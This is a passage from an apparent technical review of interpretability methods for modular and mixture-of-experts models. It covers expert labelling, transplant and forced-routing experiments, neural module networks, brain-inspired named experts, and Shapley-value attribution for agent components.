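| *RouterInterp* | Features that lead the router to select an expert | Several unrelated groups for each expert |
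| *The Expert Strikes Back* | An expert's neurons and largest outputs | Often one concept per neuron and a narrow role per expert |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Features of the layer's output that mainly come from one expert | Narrow features, about half of them exclusive to that expert |
| Ye and colleagues | Sequences of top experts across layers | Related meanings among tokens with the same path |

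An expert could handle preprocessor directives with some neurons and spices with others. Each neuron would then have a single meaning even though the expert had two, and the two kinds of token could separate again in the next layer. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) found a consistent pattern in small artificial models with 100 features and ten experts. Experts that represented more features without mixing them generally ran less often on arbitrary inputs, but much more often when those features were present. *RouterInterp* points out that an expert can represent features cleanly even if the router sends it unrelated inputs.

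Researchers still disagree about whether one short label can describe an expert. *RouterInterp* has the better evidence for the full range of tokens an expert receives, because labels based on 20 extreme passages are likely to miss its more routine work. Those labels may still be accurate when the expert contributes most.

None of these studies removed an expert to check its description. Zhuo and colleagues propose such a test, predicting that removing an expert should mainly affect the features it dominates. Herbst and colleagues also recommend checking labels by ablation. If the OLMoE expert does close LaTeX brackets, removing it should raise the error on closing brackets more than the error on other tokens. It should also raise the error on closing brackets more than removing another active expert with a similar weight and output size does.

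## What transplants and forced routing can show

Ablation removes a module's contribution, while transplants and forced routing change it. In a transplant, a researcher runs the system on one input but replaces a module's output with the output it gave on another. This can show what the module passes on and what the rest of the system does with it. In forced routing, the researcher overrides the router so that a different module runs or a module gets a different weight. This tests whether it matters which module handles an input.

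### Three answers to one question

He and Wu used a transplant to find out how their four-module language model divides its work. When the question is "Where is the football?", the module that reads people's locations is the receiver. It produces the answer, but needs a fact from the source, the module that reads who holds what. For each answer token, the modules go through four rounds of reading their records and exchanging messages through the broadcast, the weighted mixture that all of them receive.

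Suppose that in one input, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In a second input, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. The researcher runs the model on the first input but replaces the source module's message with the one it produced on the second.

| What the receiver does with the message | How the answer comes about | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | Jeff has the football, and Jeff is in the room | Room |
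| Relays it | The source had already worked out the second input's answer | Kitchen |
| Recombines it with its own records | The message names Bill, and the receiver's records place Bill in the hospital | Hospital |

If the second input had differed only in who held the football, Bill would have been in the hospital in both inputs, and relay and recombination would both have given "hospital". An ordinary transplant like this shows that the message affects the answer, but not which module worked it out. For this reason, He and Wu used only cases with three different answers, which they picked from the facts alone before seeing any model's output.

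The household assistant's bookshelf would allow the same test. Suppose last week's shelf held *Dracula*, *Emma* and *Hamlet*, and the photograph shows *Dracula* and *Emma*. In a second household, the shelf held *Dracula*, *Emma* and *Ulysses*, and the photograph shows *Dracula* and *Ulysses*. An engineer transplants the memory module's output from the second household into the first. If the assistant compares the remembered list with its own photograph, it should report *Ulysses* missing. If the memory module's output already identifies the missing book, the assistant should report *Emma*. If nothing uses that output, it should report *Hamlet*.

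### Checking the test, then using it

To check that the test detects relay when relay occurs, He and Wu built four small networks whose design fixes where the computation happens. In two of them, the part that produces the answer sees only the source's message, so the source has to work out everything. In the other two, the source sends information about a person, and the receiver looks that person up. All four networks answered all 1,024 test questions and did much worse with the channel cut. The transplant always produced the relay answer in the first two networks and the recombination answer in the other two.

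The four main models correctly answered 98% of new questions that needed both memories. Switching off the broadcast lowered their accuracy by 69 to 78 percentage points on these questions, and by at most 2.3 points on questions that needed only one memory. After the transplant, the models gave the recombination answer in 97.2% of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4% without the transplant. They gave the relay answer in 1.0% and kept the original answer in 0.7%. Replacing a message with itself changed nothing. A transplant in the last round also changed nothing, because no module reads that round's messages.

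He and Wu also traced how the message affects the receiver. When they kept the transplanted message but restored the receiver's usual memory queries, the original output returned in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. When they kept the original message and changed only the queries to those caused by the transplant, the transplant's output appeared in 2,047. Random changes of the same size to the queries left 93% to 97% of the effect intact. The message evidently determines whose record the receiver looks up. In a variant with three receivers, which held people's locations, colours and access rights, one transplanted message gave all three the right combined answer in 84% of cases, against 3% without it.

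This division of labour is about as clear as any demonstrated in a trained system, partly because the model is tiny and its modules communicate only through messages.

### What the weights revealed

He and Wu examined the routing weights in four models of the same design that they had trained on less data. The source of the message that the transplant replaces had an average weight between 0.956 and 0.995 for both directions of question. When the question names a place and asks for the object there, the two readers swap roles, and the weight moves to the other reader. A chart of the weights at this step would therefore correctly show which module's message matters.

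But the weights hardly varied with the facts. He and Wu compared them using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences and runs from 0 for identical weights to 1 for weights with no overlap. The average distance between the weights for the two inputs of a transplant was between 0.018 and 0.034. Whether Jeff or Bill had the football changed the answer but made almost no difference to the weights.

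The answers did depend on the source with the high weight. Setting that source's weight to zero for this one message reduced the number of correct answers, out of 512, from 333–364 to 198–236 when the empty option took over the weight, and to 168–266 when the other modules shared it. But the effect was not proportional to the weight, as the transplant still had 46% to 60% of its full effect at a weight of 0.3.

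He and Wu then trained counterparts of the main models with the weights of the four modules and the empty option each fixed at 1/5. The table gives totals for four models of each kind, out of 2,048 cases.

| Measure | Learned weights | Weights fixed at 1/5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 2,006 | 2,001 |
| Correct answers with the broadcast off | 488 | 495 |
| Recombination answers after transplanting one message | 1,990 | 1,835 |
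| Recombination answers after transplanting the source's messages from three rounds | 2,001 | 2,001 |

The models with fixed weights are just as accurate as those with learned weights and divide the work in the same way, even though fixed weights carry no information about the task. They are a trained counterpart to the invented assistant whose three modules all had a constant weight of 1/3. The only clear difference is that learned weights concentrate the content in a single message, while fixed weights leave it spread over several rounds. The learned weights therefore showed which module was sending and when, but only the transplant showed that the module was sending a person's name and not a place.

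### Same design, different division of labour

He and Wu also trained two models in which the source could read both sets of records, using the same starting point and order of examples. For one, they scrambled the receiver's records during training, so that only the source could work out the answer. Both models answered nearly every question, and both failed without the broadcast. An ordinary transplant changed the output to the second input's answer in all 512 cases for both models. With three-answer transplants on the same questions, the model trained with scrambled records relayed in all 512 cases, and the other recombined in all 512. Scrambling the records in a quarter of the training examples was enough to make relay the usual result.

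In a different design, one module read all the records, and the output stage could read the broadcast directly. The modules themselves did not use the broadcast. Replacing their copy with one from another input changed none of 2,048 outputs. The system had a router, specialised modules and a shared channel, but a single module did all the reasoning.

Ablation can fail to reveal that a model uses messages it could do without. In another pair of models, He and Wu added a second route between the two readers and switched the broadcast off on half of the training examples, so that either route could support the answer. Zeroing the broadcast in the finished models reduced the number of correct answers by only 22 and 6 out of 512. Yet transplanting one message changed 76 and 134 answers to the recombination answer, compared with 3 and 2 for random noise of the same size.

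Part of this misjudgement comes from replacing the broadcast with zeros, which training had specifically prepared the models to handle. When the replacement was a broadcast from another input, the models gave 96 and 84 fewer correct answers. A more careful ablation would therefore have revealed some of the dependence, but not what the messages contained.

The test also worked, though less cleanly, in an ordinary language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The model first named an object's owner and then looked up that name in a table of locker codes. Transplanting the internal representation of the name raised the number of recombination answers from 12 to 71 out of 128. The main obstacle to wider use is that a researcher has to know the facts well enough to predict three different answers. That should be feasible for a memory module with its own records, but it is much harder for one of 128 experts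 in a layer, because an expert's output has no agreed meaning.

### Forcing tokens onto chosen experts

Changing the route is easier when the experts are unnamed. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) did this in *What MoE Routing Controls*, mainly with Qwen3-30B-A3B. To build a path for religion, they took tokens such as "prayer" and "scripture", recorded the top-ranked expert for each token in every layer, and kept the most common one per layer. They then added a constant s to that expert's score while the model generated text, usually with s = 8 in each of 16 middle layers. The router still chose the other seven experts.

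The added constant also changes the expert's weight. If the expert would otherwise have a share p of the weight among the selected experts, its new share is

p′ = p eˢ / (1 − p + p eˢ)

With s = 8, a target expert's share of 0.01 becomes 0.97, so that expert produces nearly all of the layer's output. As a control, Athmaram and colleagues added the same constant to one random expert per layer.

Their clearest result concerns format. They used the colon, which Ye and colleagues had found takes different routes in different contexts. After a colon that introduces a type in Python code, the model normally writes something like "float". Forcing this colon onto the path for clock times raised the share of digits in the output from 0.087 to 0.792, while forcing it onto a random path lowered the share to 0.018. Athmaram and colleagues report a 44-fold increase over the random path, but the increase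 over the unmodified model is about ninefold. The examples they print are strings of digits rather than recognisable times. The route clearly influences the form of the text, although "clock time" may be too specific a name for what this path does.

The results for topics were weaker. The religion path was built from Chinese words and applied to 60 neutral English prompts, so the model couldn't raise the measured words just by repeating the tokens used to build the path. The probability of English religion words was 7.1 times as high as on the random path (0.0083 compared with 0.0012), but the text hardly changed. A path for money raised the probability of money words 3.6-fold, but they made up only about 1% of the text, no more than with the random path.

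Athmaram and colleagues suggest that formats reach the text because they reinforce themselves, since a digit makes further digits more likely. Results from forcing only the first four of 12 tokens support this, because digits made up 0.60 of the output, more than those four tokens could supply. The push towards a topic such as religion may simply be too weak to show in a short text, whether or not religious words reinforce themselves. Religious words had a probability of 0.0083, about one token in 120, whereas forcing the clock-time path gave clock-time tokens a probability of 0.457.

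Of the nine topic paths, religion and money had strong effects when forced and law had a weak one, while medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion and time had no reliable effect. Forcing the nature path raised the probability of religion words and lowered that of nature words. The tokens usually routed along a path are therefore a poor guide to what forcing that path will do.

### Which expert runs and how much it counts

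Forcing an expert could affect the output because of what the expert computes or merely because one expert has taken over the layer. Athmaram and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by setting the weight directly. A top-ranked expert has a weight of about 0.42 normally and about 0.96 under the bias. At 0.42, the religion experts still raised the probability of religion words to 3.45 times its normal level, with a 95% interval from 1.44 to 9.82. At 0.125, an equal share among eight experts, the effect disappeared. Random experts didn't raise the probability above normal at any weight. At full strength, the religion path also did better than paths of experts that ran equally often or had outputs of similar size.

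The researchers conclude that the expert's identity determines the direction of the effect and its weight determines the size. This fits the religion results, but the evidence at a realistic weight is thin. At a weight of 0.42, the effect wasn't significant on a second list of religion words, which they hadn't used to build the path. They also set the weights before the model rescaled them, so the nominal 0.42 was about 0.55 in practice.

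Results from other models depended heavily on how each model weights its selected experts. OLMoE doesn't rescale these weights to sum to 1, so the bias raised their total from about 0.4 to 0.98, and the format effect did not appear. When Athmaram and colleagues kept the total at its usual level, the share of digits rose from 0.043 to 0.281, but only 4 of 40 outputs began with a valid time.

*Beyond Routing* (2026) isolated the effect of the weights by keeping the same eight experts running in OLMoE, with the same total weight, and changing only how that weight was divided among them. The rank correlation between an expert's weight and its usefulness was only 0.030. The top-ranked expert was the best one to receive all the weight on 17.2% of tokens, not far above the 12.5% expected by chance. At least in this model, the router's choice of experts may matter more than how it ranks them once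 chosen.

Athmaram and colleagues also tested whether the religion experts matter when the router selects them on its own. They removed one such expert in one layer and compared the effect with that of removing a matched expert from outside the path. Removing the religion expert lowered the probability of religion words by 0.26 percentage points more than removing the matched expert did, with an interval from 0.62 points lower to 0.04 points higher. With controls matched for output size, the difference was 0.09 points. Neither result shows a reliable selective drop. The test for clock times couldn't have shown much, because the model already gave the expected tokens a probability of 99.98%.

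The null result from removing an expert is consistent with the forcing result. Forcing gave one expert in each of 16 layers an unusually high weight, while removal took out one expert in a single layer, where the remaining experts could compensate. Removing a single expert did shift predictions in the much smaller model studied in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, so the null result may not hold for every design.

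### Replacing one expert with another

In *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often replacing an expert changes the routing in later layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma4-26B-A4B. At the last token of a multiple-choice question, they replaced one active expert with an inactive one in each of two or three layers. They recorded how much this changed the gap between the model's scores for the correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer.

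At least one other layer then selected different experts in 91.5% of cases in Qwen3.6 and 83.5% in Gemma4. The gap between the two answers changed by an average of 0.108 in Qwen3.6 and 0.401 in Gemma4. The scale is logarithmic, so these changes multiply or divide the odds between the answers by about 1.1 and 1.5.

When Xu, Zhang and colleagues held the later layers to their original experts, the average size of the effect was still 91.2% of its normal value in Qwen3.6 and 92.8% in Gemma4. They warn against concluding that later routing accounts for 9% of the effect. The average can stay the same while individual effects change. For example, if two replacements normally have effects of 0.10 and 0.02, and holding the later experts fixed turns these into 0.02 and 0.10, the average is unchanged although each effect has changed by 0.08. Something similar happened in the real models. In Qwen3.6,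 fixing the later experts changed a replacement's effect by 0.058 on average, more than half the size of the average effect.

The effects of single replacements didn't simply add up either. Summing them to predict the five most influential of 32 combinations identified 69% of the top combinations in Qwen3.6 and 77% in Gemma4. A measured effect therefore depends on both the expert and the routes that follow from it, and an engineer can't assume that changing two modules together will produce the sum of their separate effects.

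### What a module can do and what it normally does

Forcing a route shows what the model does on that route, which it might never take otherwise. If the household assistant's owner forces a question about the past through the reasoning module and gets a good answer, that module can answer the question, but the assistant may still normally rely on memory.

The gap between what modules can do and what they do in normal use can be large. Yoon and colleagues took correct solutions to mathematics problems and, at each token, compared the router's choice in the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B with 32 alternative sets of eight experts. On 79% of tokens, nearly every route gave the right next token a probability close to 1. On the 7% of tokens where the alternatives did worst on average, the router's choice gave the right next token a probability of 40.2%, while the best of the 33 routes gave it 60.6%.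 The router's choice was the best route on only 0.8% of these tokens.

The comparison makes the router look somewhat worse than it is. The best of 33 routes, picked with knowledge of the right token, will beat almost any single choice partly by luck. The alternatives were also random variations on the router's own scores, so its choice lay near the middle of the range and would seldom be the best or the worst. It was among the top ten 36.7% of the time, a little above the 30.3% expected by chance. Better evidence that the router left some of the experts' ability unused comes from retraining only the last layer's router, which has less than 0.001% of the parameters. This was enough to shift the model's success rate on competition problems.

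*Seeing but Not Thinking* (Xu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap in a case closer to perception and reasoning modules. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B solved 92.8% of a set of mathematics problems given as text, but only 87.4% to 89.0% of the same problems given as images, and most of the additional failures were errors of reasoning rather than reading. The experts that ran more often on mathematics were concentrated in the middle layers, where the routing for images differed more from the routing for text as the images became more complex. Raising these experts' scores improved results on visual reasoning tasks by up to 3.17%, so they can evidently contribute more than they do under the router's usual choices. This doesn't show that their underuse caused the original failures, because the same boost might also help with problems given as text.

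An intervention may also produce its effect through a part of the network that is never active in normal use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) showed how this can happen when researchers transplant only one direction of a module's activity. Suppose the activity has two coordinates. The first differs between inputs, but later layers ignore it. The second affects the answer, but is always 0 in normal use. If the activity is (0, 0) on one input and (2, 0) on another, transplanting only the diagonal component from the second input into the first gives (1, 1). The second coordinate is now active and changes the answer. Transplanting the whole vector gives (2, 0), which correctly has no effect.

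Interventions optimised to produce a given answer are especially likely to work through such routes. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu (2026) gave language models planted pathways that stayed inactive on every test prompt, then used a standard method to search for a direction whose transplant would give the expected answer. On a grammatical gender task, in the setting where the planted pathways showed up in individual units, 81% to 100% of the method's successes worked mainly through those pathways. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that checking whether the altered activity is of a normal size isn't enough to rule this out, because a change along one direction is no larger than the change to the whole vector. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) adds that activity outside the normal range is sometimes harmless, so each case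 needs its own check.

He and Wu's transplant stands up well to this objection. They moved whole messages that the source wrote on real inputs, and didn't search for a direction that works. They also wrote out the world that the transplant imitates, in which Bill has the football and is in the hospital, and ran the model on it normally. The transplanted output matched the normal output in 2,021 of 2,048 cases, including some in which the model was wrong. Together with the large drop when the broadcast is off, this is good evidence that the models normally work this way.

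The forced paths of Athmaram and colleagues are more exposed to this problem. Even with OLMoE's total weight kept at its usual level, the unmodified model assigned very low probability to the forced text, with an average error of 5.9 nats per token, compared with 0.8 for its own text. They leave open whether routing carries meaning in normal use, and propose removing whole paths as the next test. That test would need to remove the religion experts from many layers at once, on text where the router itself had selected them, and compare the damage with that from removing other experts of equal weight in the same layers.

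## Whether named modules do what their names say

A name such as "memory" shows only what the designer meant a module to do, and the module may have learned to do something else in training. Researchers therefore have to work out what a named module does, just as they would for an unnamed expert, before they can read a chart of the weights as a description of how the system solves a problem.

### Neural module networks

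Neural module networks, a design from 2016, turn a question into a short program and run one trained module for each step. For "How many red books are on the shelf?", the program could be count(filter[red](find[books])). If the modules do what their names say, the find module marks every book in the photograph, the filter module keeps the red ones, and the count module counts them.

Training usually rewards only the final answer, so a module can do something other than what its name says. Suppose a program counts the red books on a shelf by finding all the books, filtering for the red ones and counting those. The shelf holds ten books, three of them red. If the find module marks only the red books and the filter module passes them all on, the answer is still three. The program then appears to explain the answer, but it describes steps the system didn't take.

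Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, tested for this by checking each module's output as well as the final answer. They collected the correct intermediate outputs for 536 statements about pairs of photographs and 215 questions about passages of text. For photographs, they scored a module by its precision P, the fraction of marked objects that are correct, and its recall R, the fraction of correct objects that it marked:

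F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

In the bookshelf example, the find module has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.3, so its F1 score is 0.46 even though the system answers correctly. Subramanian and colleagues found that real modules trained only on final answers did not reliably perform the operations they were named for, even when the researchers supplied the correct program.

One remedy was to limit what a module could do. A count module that takes the image as input can learn to find and filter objects itself, so training does little to make the other modules learn their intended functions. A module that only adds up probabilities can't do this, but it would count 20 boxes with a 5% probability each as one object that isn't there. Subramanian and colleagues also tried a compromise, a module with fewer than 300 parameters that learns to ignore overlapping and improbable boxes without access to the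 image.

Leaving out a module can also change what the others do. If a system has no module that picks the largest number and the question is about the longest touchdown, the find module has to select that touchdown itself instead of finding all the touchdowns.

The other main remedy was to train each module's output directly. For photographs, Subramanian and colleagues pre-trained the find and filter modules on a separate dataset with labelled objects. They report that their changes to the modules and the training made the intermediate outputs much more faithful, with little loss of accuracy. The household assistant's designer could take the same precautions, such as giving the reasoning module the list of titles from perception but not the photograph.

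### Four experts named after brain networks

*Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues, 2025) applies named modules to language models. Each layer has four experts, called Language, Logic, Social and World after four networks in the human brain. Each expert starts as a copy of the model's original layer, including its attention mechanism, so the four differ only in name before training. A router sends each token to one expert per layer.

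The training has three stages:

1. The experts train on 3,055 worked solutions to problems. GPT-4o labelled each phrase with one of the four names, and the tokens in that phrase train only the matching expert.
2. The researchers freeze the experts and train the router on the same solutions. Its objective is to predict the next token, not to reproduce the labels.
3. The whole model trains on 939,000 ordinary examples of instructions and responses, without labels.

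The labelled examples make up only about 0.3% of the total, but the division of tokens among the experts changed very little during the third stage. In the finished 1-billion-parameter model, questions about social situations went mainly to the Social expert and arithmetic mainly to Logic. The early layers relied on the Language expert whatever the subject, although the training didn't require this.

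The match between questions and experts is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-5 wrote the test questions from the same descriptions of brain networks that GPT-4o had used to label the training phrases. A test on 1,000 six-word sentences is more convincing, because people had rated them independently. The Social expert's routing probability correlated at 0.7 with ratings of how much a sentence was about someone's mental state.

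AlKhamissi and colleagues then removed one expert at a time. Accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, fell sharply without the Logic expert and rose slightly without the Social expert. Removing the Language expert substantially lowered accuracy on most benchmarks. The results were more mixed on MMLU and on BBH, a varied set of reasoning tasks, where some groups of questions depended on one expert and others on several.

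The drop in mathematics is good evidence that the model needs the Logic expert for these problems. However, Logic processes many more tokens than Social does on mathematics, so removing it disturbs more of the computation. A fairer comparison would reroute equal numbers of tokens. In the online demonstration, *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoner (MiCRo) Expert Routing Visualizer*, the remaining experts process a disabled expert's tokens. If the benchmark tests used the same rule, the drop shows that the other three experts couldn't replace Logic, which rules out the possibility that the experts are interchangeable and only the router is selective.

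The name "Logic" may still be too broad. Of the 1,027 examples chosen to train this expert, 627 were mathematics problems and only 200 were logic problems, so it might be better described as a mathematics module. Removing it and comparing the damage on verbal logic puzzles with the damage on arithmetic would help to decide which name fits better.

AlKhamissi and colleagues also used localisers, which neuroscientists use to find brain networks by comparing responses to different kinds of stimulus. The localiser for demanding problems identified the Logic expert. The language localiser identified the Language expert in the early layers but the World expert in the later ones. The localiser for reasoning about other minds did not single out the Social expert very well, perhaps because it used only ten pairs of examples.

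### Whether a trained-in division is less real

The labels largely determined which expert got which role. If GPT-4o's "logic" and "social" labels had been swapped, the expert called Social would presumably have learned mathematics. But the finished system can still depend on a division of labour that began arbitrarily, as with frozen random routers.

The second stage of training provides some evidence that the experts differ. The router had no labels to copy in that stage, and it learned to send mathematics to the Logic expert because that improved its predictions. The labels were also not enough on their own to produce the intended routing. When AlKhamissi and colleagues gave the experts separate feed-forward networks but shared attention, the same training produced that routing in a 1-billion-parameter model but not in a 3-billion-parameter one.

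These experiments can't show that a model would develop this division on its own, or that the division is the best one. The 1-billion-parameter model with assigned roles averaged 25.1% over four benchmarks, compared with 22.2% for a model with the same layout but no assigned roles and 25.4% for an undivided model. At 3 billion parameters, the scores were 39.4%, 37.8% and 41.3%. Assigning roles recovered most of the performance lost by splitting the smaller model and less than half of that lost by splitting the larger one, but did not beat the undivided model at either size.

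The division also makes the model easier to steer. With only the Language and Social experts active, its replies became more empathetic, and with only Language and Logic they became more analytical. The evidence is a handful of example replies. They show what the experts do when the others are missing, which may differ from what they do in the full model.

### Modules whose roles are fixed in advance

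A designer can avoid much of this uncertainty by building or training a module for its job and then freezing it. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen did this in their addition system, whose vision, digit and increment modules communicate through a shared workspace. In the simpler version, the incrementer is a hand-made rule that advances a digit by one, and only the router learns. In the version with handwritten digits, the incrementer is a trained network, so they checked its output for each digit and found it had learned much the same rule.

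When the modules' functions are known, the routing weights show how the system schedules them. Learning a schedule of steps also helped the system with new problems. During training, the researchers left out some of the numbers to be added. The simpler version did better on those numbers than two standard networks in all but one condition.

But even here, the weights don't show how much work a module does. In the simpler version, the "vision" module passes on a ready-made code for the digit unchanged, while in the other version it encodes a handwritten image. The sequence of weights could be the same for both. The router receives only the number to be added, not the digit in the picture, so its weights also can't show what the vision module received.

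Even a module with a known function can have a high weight when it isn't useful. In the handwritten version, the router often kept running the incrementer after the system had given its answer. In an extreme case, an "add 1" problem over 20 steps might use vision once, the digit module once and the incrementer 18 times. The incrementer's average weight would be 0.9, although only one of its 18 steps contributed to the answer.

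Fixing a module's inputs guarantees less about what it does than fixing its function. He and Wu's design fixed which records each module could read, but models with the same layout still divided the reasoning differently.

### Separation without built-in modules

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* that a division of labour also develops without named modules. They studied six ordinary language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks covering language and formal, physical and social reasoning. Each task contains pairs of nearly identical inputs with different answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16".

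They scored each neuron by

(activity on original − activity on alternative) × g

where g estimates how much the model's preference for the right answer changes per unit of activity. A neuron with activities of 4 and 1 and a g of 0.2 scores 0.6. It has to respond to the difference between the inputs and also affect the answer to get a high score.

For each task, Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1% of neurons with positive scores. Two tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of their combined neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains. An algorithm that grouped the tasks by this overlap, without being told the domains, largely recovered the same four groups.

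The scores are only estimates, so the researchers also intervened on the neurons directly. They took the top neurons for one task, ran the model on another, and set those neurons to the activity they would have had on the alternative input. Using a different task avoids the circularity of choosing neurons for their effect on a task and then showing that they affect it. The table gives the drop in accuracy in percentage points. Its last column comes from a further test, on Qwen2.5-32B alone, that set the neurons to their average activity instead.

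| Domain | Other tasks in the domain, swapped activity | Tasks in other domains, swapped activity | Other tasks in the domain, average activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 8.0 |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

The pattern is quite robust, because when the neurons were given average activity instead, the drop in other domains was only about 0.6 points. Disrupting a domain's own neurons harms its tasks more than it harms other domains' tasks, and more than disrupting other domains' neurons does. This resembles a double dissociation, although Han and colleagues compared each domain with the other three combined, not with each one separately. But the main result, a drop of 25.9 points within domains and 2.5 across them, overstates how much the models depend on these neurons. The swapped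 activity carries information about the wrong answer, so it pushes the model towards that answer as well as removing information needed for the right one. The within-domain average also gives most weight to formal reasoning, which accounts for 380 of the 580 comparisons. Weighting each domain equally reduces the average drop to 19.1 points.

The evidence for a separate social domain is the weakest. In the main test across six models, the difference between social tasks and other tasks was not statistically significant (p = 0.074). The separation between domains is strongest among the most important neurons. When Han and colleagues kept the top 5% of neurons, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% between them.

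Tasks in the same domain use similar words, which might explain why they share neurons. To test this, Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2, which could do the language tasks but not the reasoning ones, and found only a weak separation, mostly between language and everything else. They also grouped the tasks by the similarity of their prompts. With the best of four similarity measures, the match between these groups and the domains scored 0.39, compared with 0.78 for groups based on neurons, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance.

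These controls make it unlikely that wording explains the whole result. The GPT-2 comparison is less informative than it seems. GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer for both inputs in a reasoning pair, so the method had little successful reasoning to trace. The prompt comparison also doesn't account for the form of the answers. Many of the formal tasks require a number, and some of the shared neurons may just help produce numbers. Nine of the 20 formal tasks are arithmetic in various formats, so a large overlap among them is unsurprising.

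Han and colleagues conclude that models develop the same organisation as the brain, possibly because separate neurons keep different computations from interfering. They acknowledge that many of the tasks have not been tested on human brains, so the match is partly a hypothesis. The result also concerns neurons scattered within the same layers, not separate components. It makes the four experts in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* seem less arbitrary, since training may have reinforced a division that language models tend towards anyway. But *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* uses models with at most 3 billion parameters, while the smallest that Han and colleagues studied has 24 billion.

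### Components of language-model agents

Engineers also use functional names for the parts of agents, systems in which a language model works through a task in several steps. An agent might have a planning component that breaks the task into parts, a reasoning component that chooses the next action, an action component that carries it out and a reflection component that reviews the result. These components may all be the same language model with different instructions, in which case they have no separate parameters and there may be no routing weights to compare.

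To measure what such components contribute, researchers can borrow the Shapley value from game theory. It averages how much a component improves performance over every order in which someone could add the components. For N components, the value of component i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where S runs over the sets of components without i, |S| is the size of the set, and v is the success rate. With only memory and reasoning, there are two possible orders, so memory's value is

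φ_memory = ½ [v(memory) − v(neither)] + ½ [v(both) − v(reasoning)]

Suppose the assistant succeeds on 20% of questions with neither component and 80% with both. The table shows three ways this could happen.

| Relation | Memory only | Reasoning only | Shapley value of each | Loss if memory is removed from the full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 50% | 50% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Redundant | 80% | 80% | 0.3 | 0 |
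| Each needs the other | 20% | 20% | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The two Shapley values always add up to the total improvement, here 0.6. Unlike a single ablation, they give credit to redundant components. But the same value of 0.3 can occur in three very different systems, so the success rate for each combination is worth reporting too.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, used Shapley values in CapaBench, a benchmark of more than 1,500 tasks such as shopping, booking tickets, mathematics and controlling robots. They started with an agent whose planning, reasoning, action and reflection components all ran on a small model, Llama3-8B, and substituted a test model in all 16 possible combinations of components. They report that components with high Shapley values consistently improved performance when combined.

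CapaBench measures the benefit of upgrading a module's model, not the importance of the module's function. If the test model plans no better than Llama3-8B, planning gets a value near zero, even if the agent would fail without a plan. The value helps an engineer decide where to spend money on a stronger model, but it doesn't show whether the planning component does the agent's planning.

*More Is Not Always Better* (2026) comes closer to ablation because it tested all 32 combinations of including or leaving out five components in an agent with an 8-billion-parameter model. It used two benchmarks, HotpotQA, which requires combining facts, and GSM8K, which consists of mathematics problems.

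| Component | Shapley value, HotpotQA | Shapley value, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +0.177 | +0.194 |
| Reasoning | +0.028 | +0.023 |
| Reflection | +0.004 | +0.065 |
| Memory | −0.016 | +0.015 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.057 |

Tool use was by far the most valuable component, and planning lowered performance on average in both tests. On 100 GSM8K problems, the agent with tools, reasoning and reflection solved 43%. The agent with all five components solved 24%, hardly more than the 22% solved with tools alone.

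These values depend heavily on the agent and the tasks. The five GSM8K values add up to 0.240, the same as the success rate with all five components, which implies that the agent scored zero with none of them. Yet AlKhamissi and colleagues' undivided 3-billion-parameter model solved 58.0% of GSM8K problems on its own. The large value for tools may therefore partly reflect how little this agent could do without them. Memory also can't help much when each question is independent of the others.

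A component can have a negative value and still do what its name implies. The planning component, for example, may write sensible plans that the model then follows badly. To check the name, a researcher would have to judge the plans directly, as Subramanian and colleagues judged the outputs of their modules, and then test whether the agent acts differently when given a different plan.

### Perception, memory and reasoning together

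The systems with the best evidence have different modules from the household assistant's. *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* combines routing data with ablations, but it processes only text, and its World expert covers general knowledge, not a record of what was on a shelf last week. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen report weights for a vision module, but their system has no memory module. He and Wu tested memory modules thoroughly, but in a model without perception. The experiment accompanying Luthra's proposal measures how stable a language model's features are, not how the proposed router behaves. None of these works reports both weights over perception, memory and reasoning modules and ablations or probes of those same three modules.
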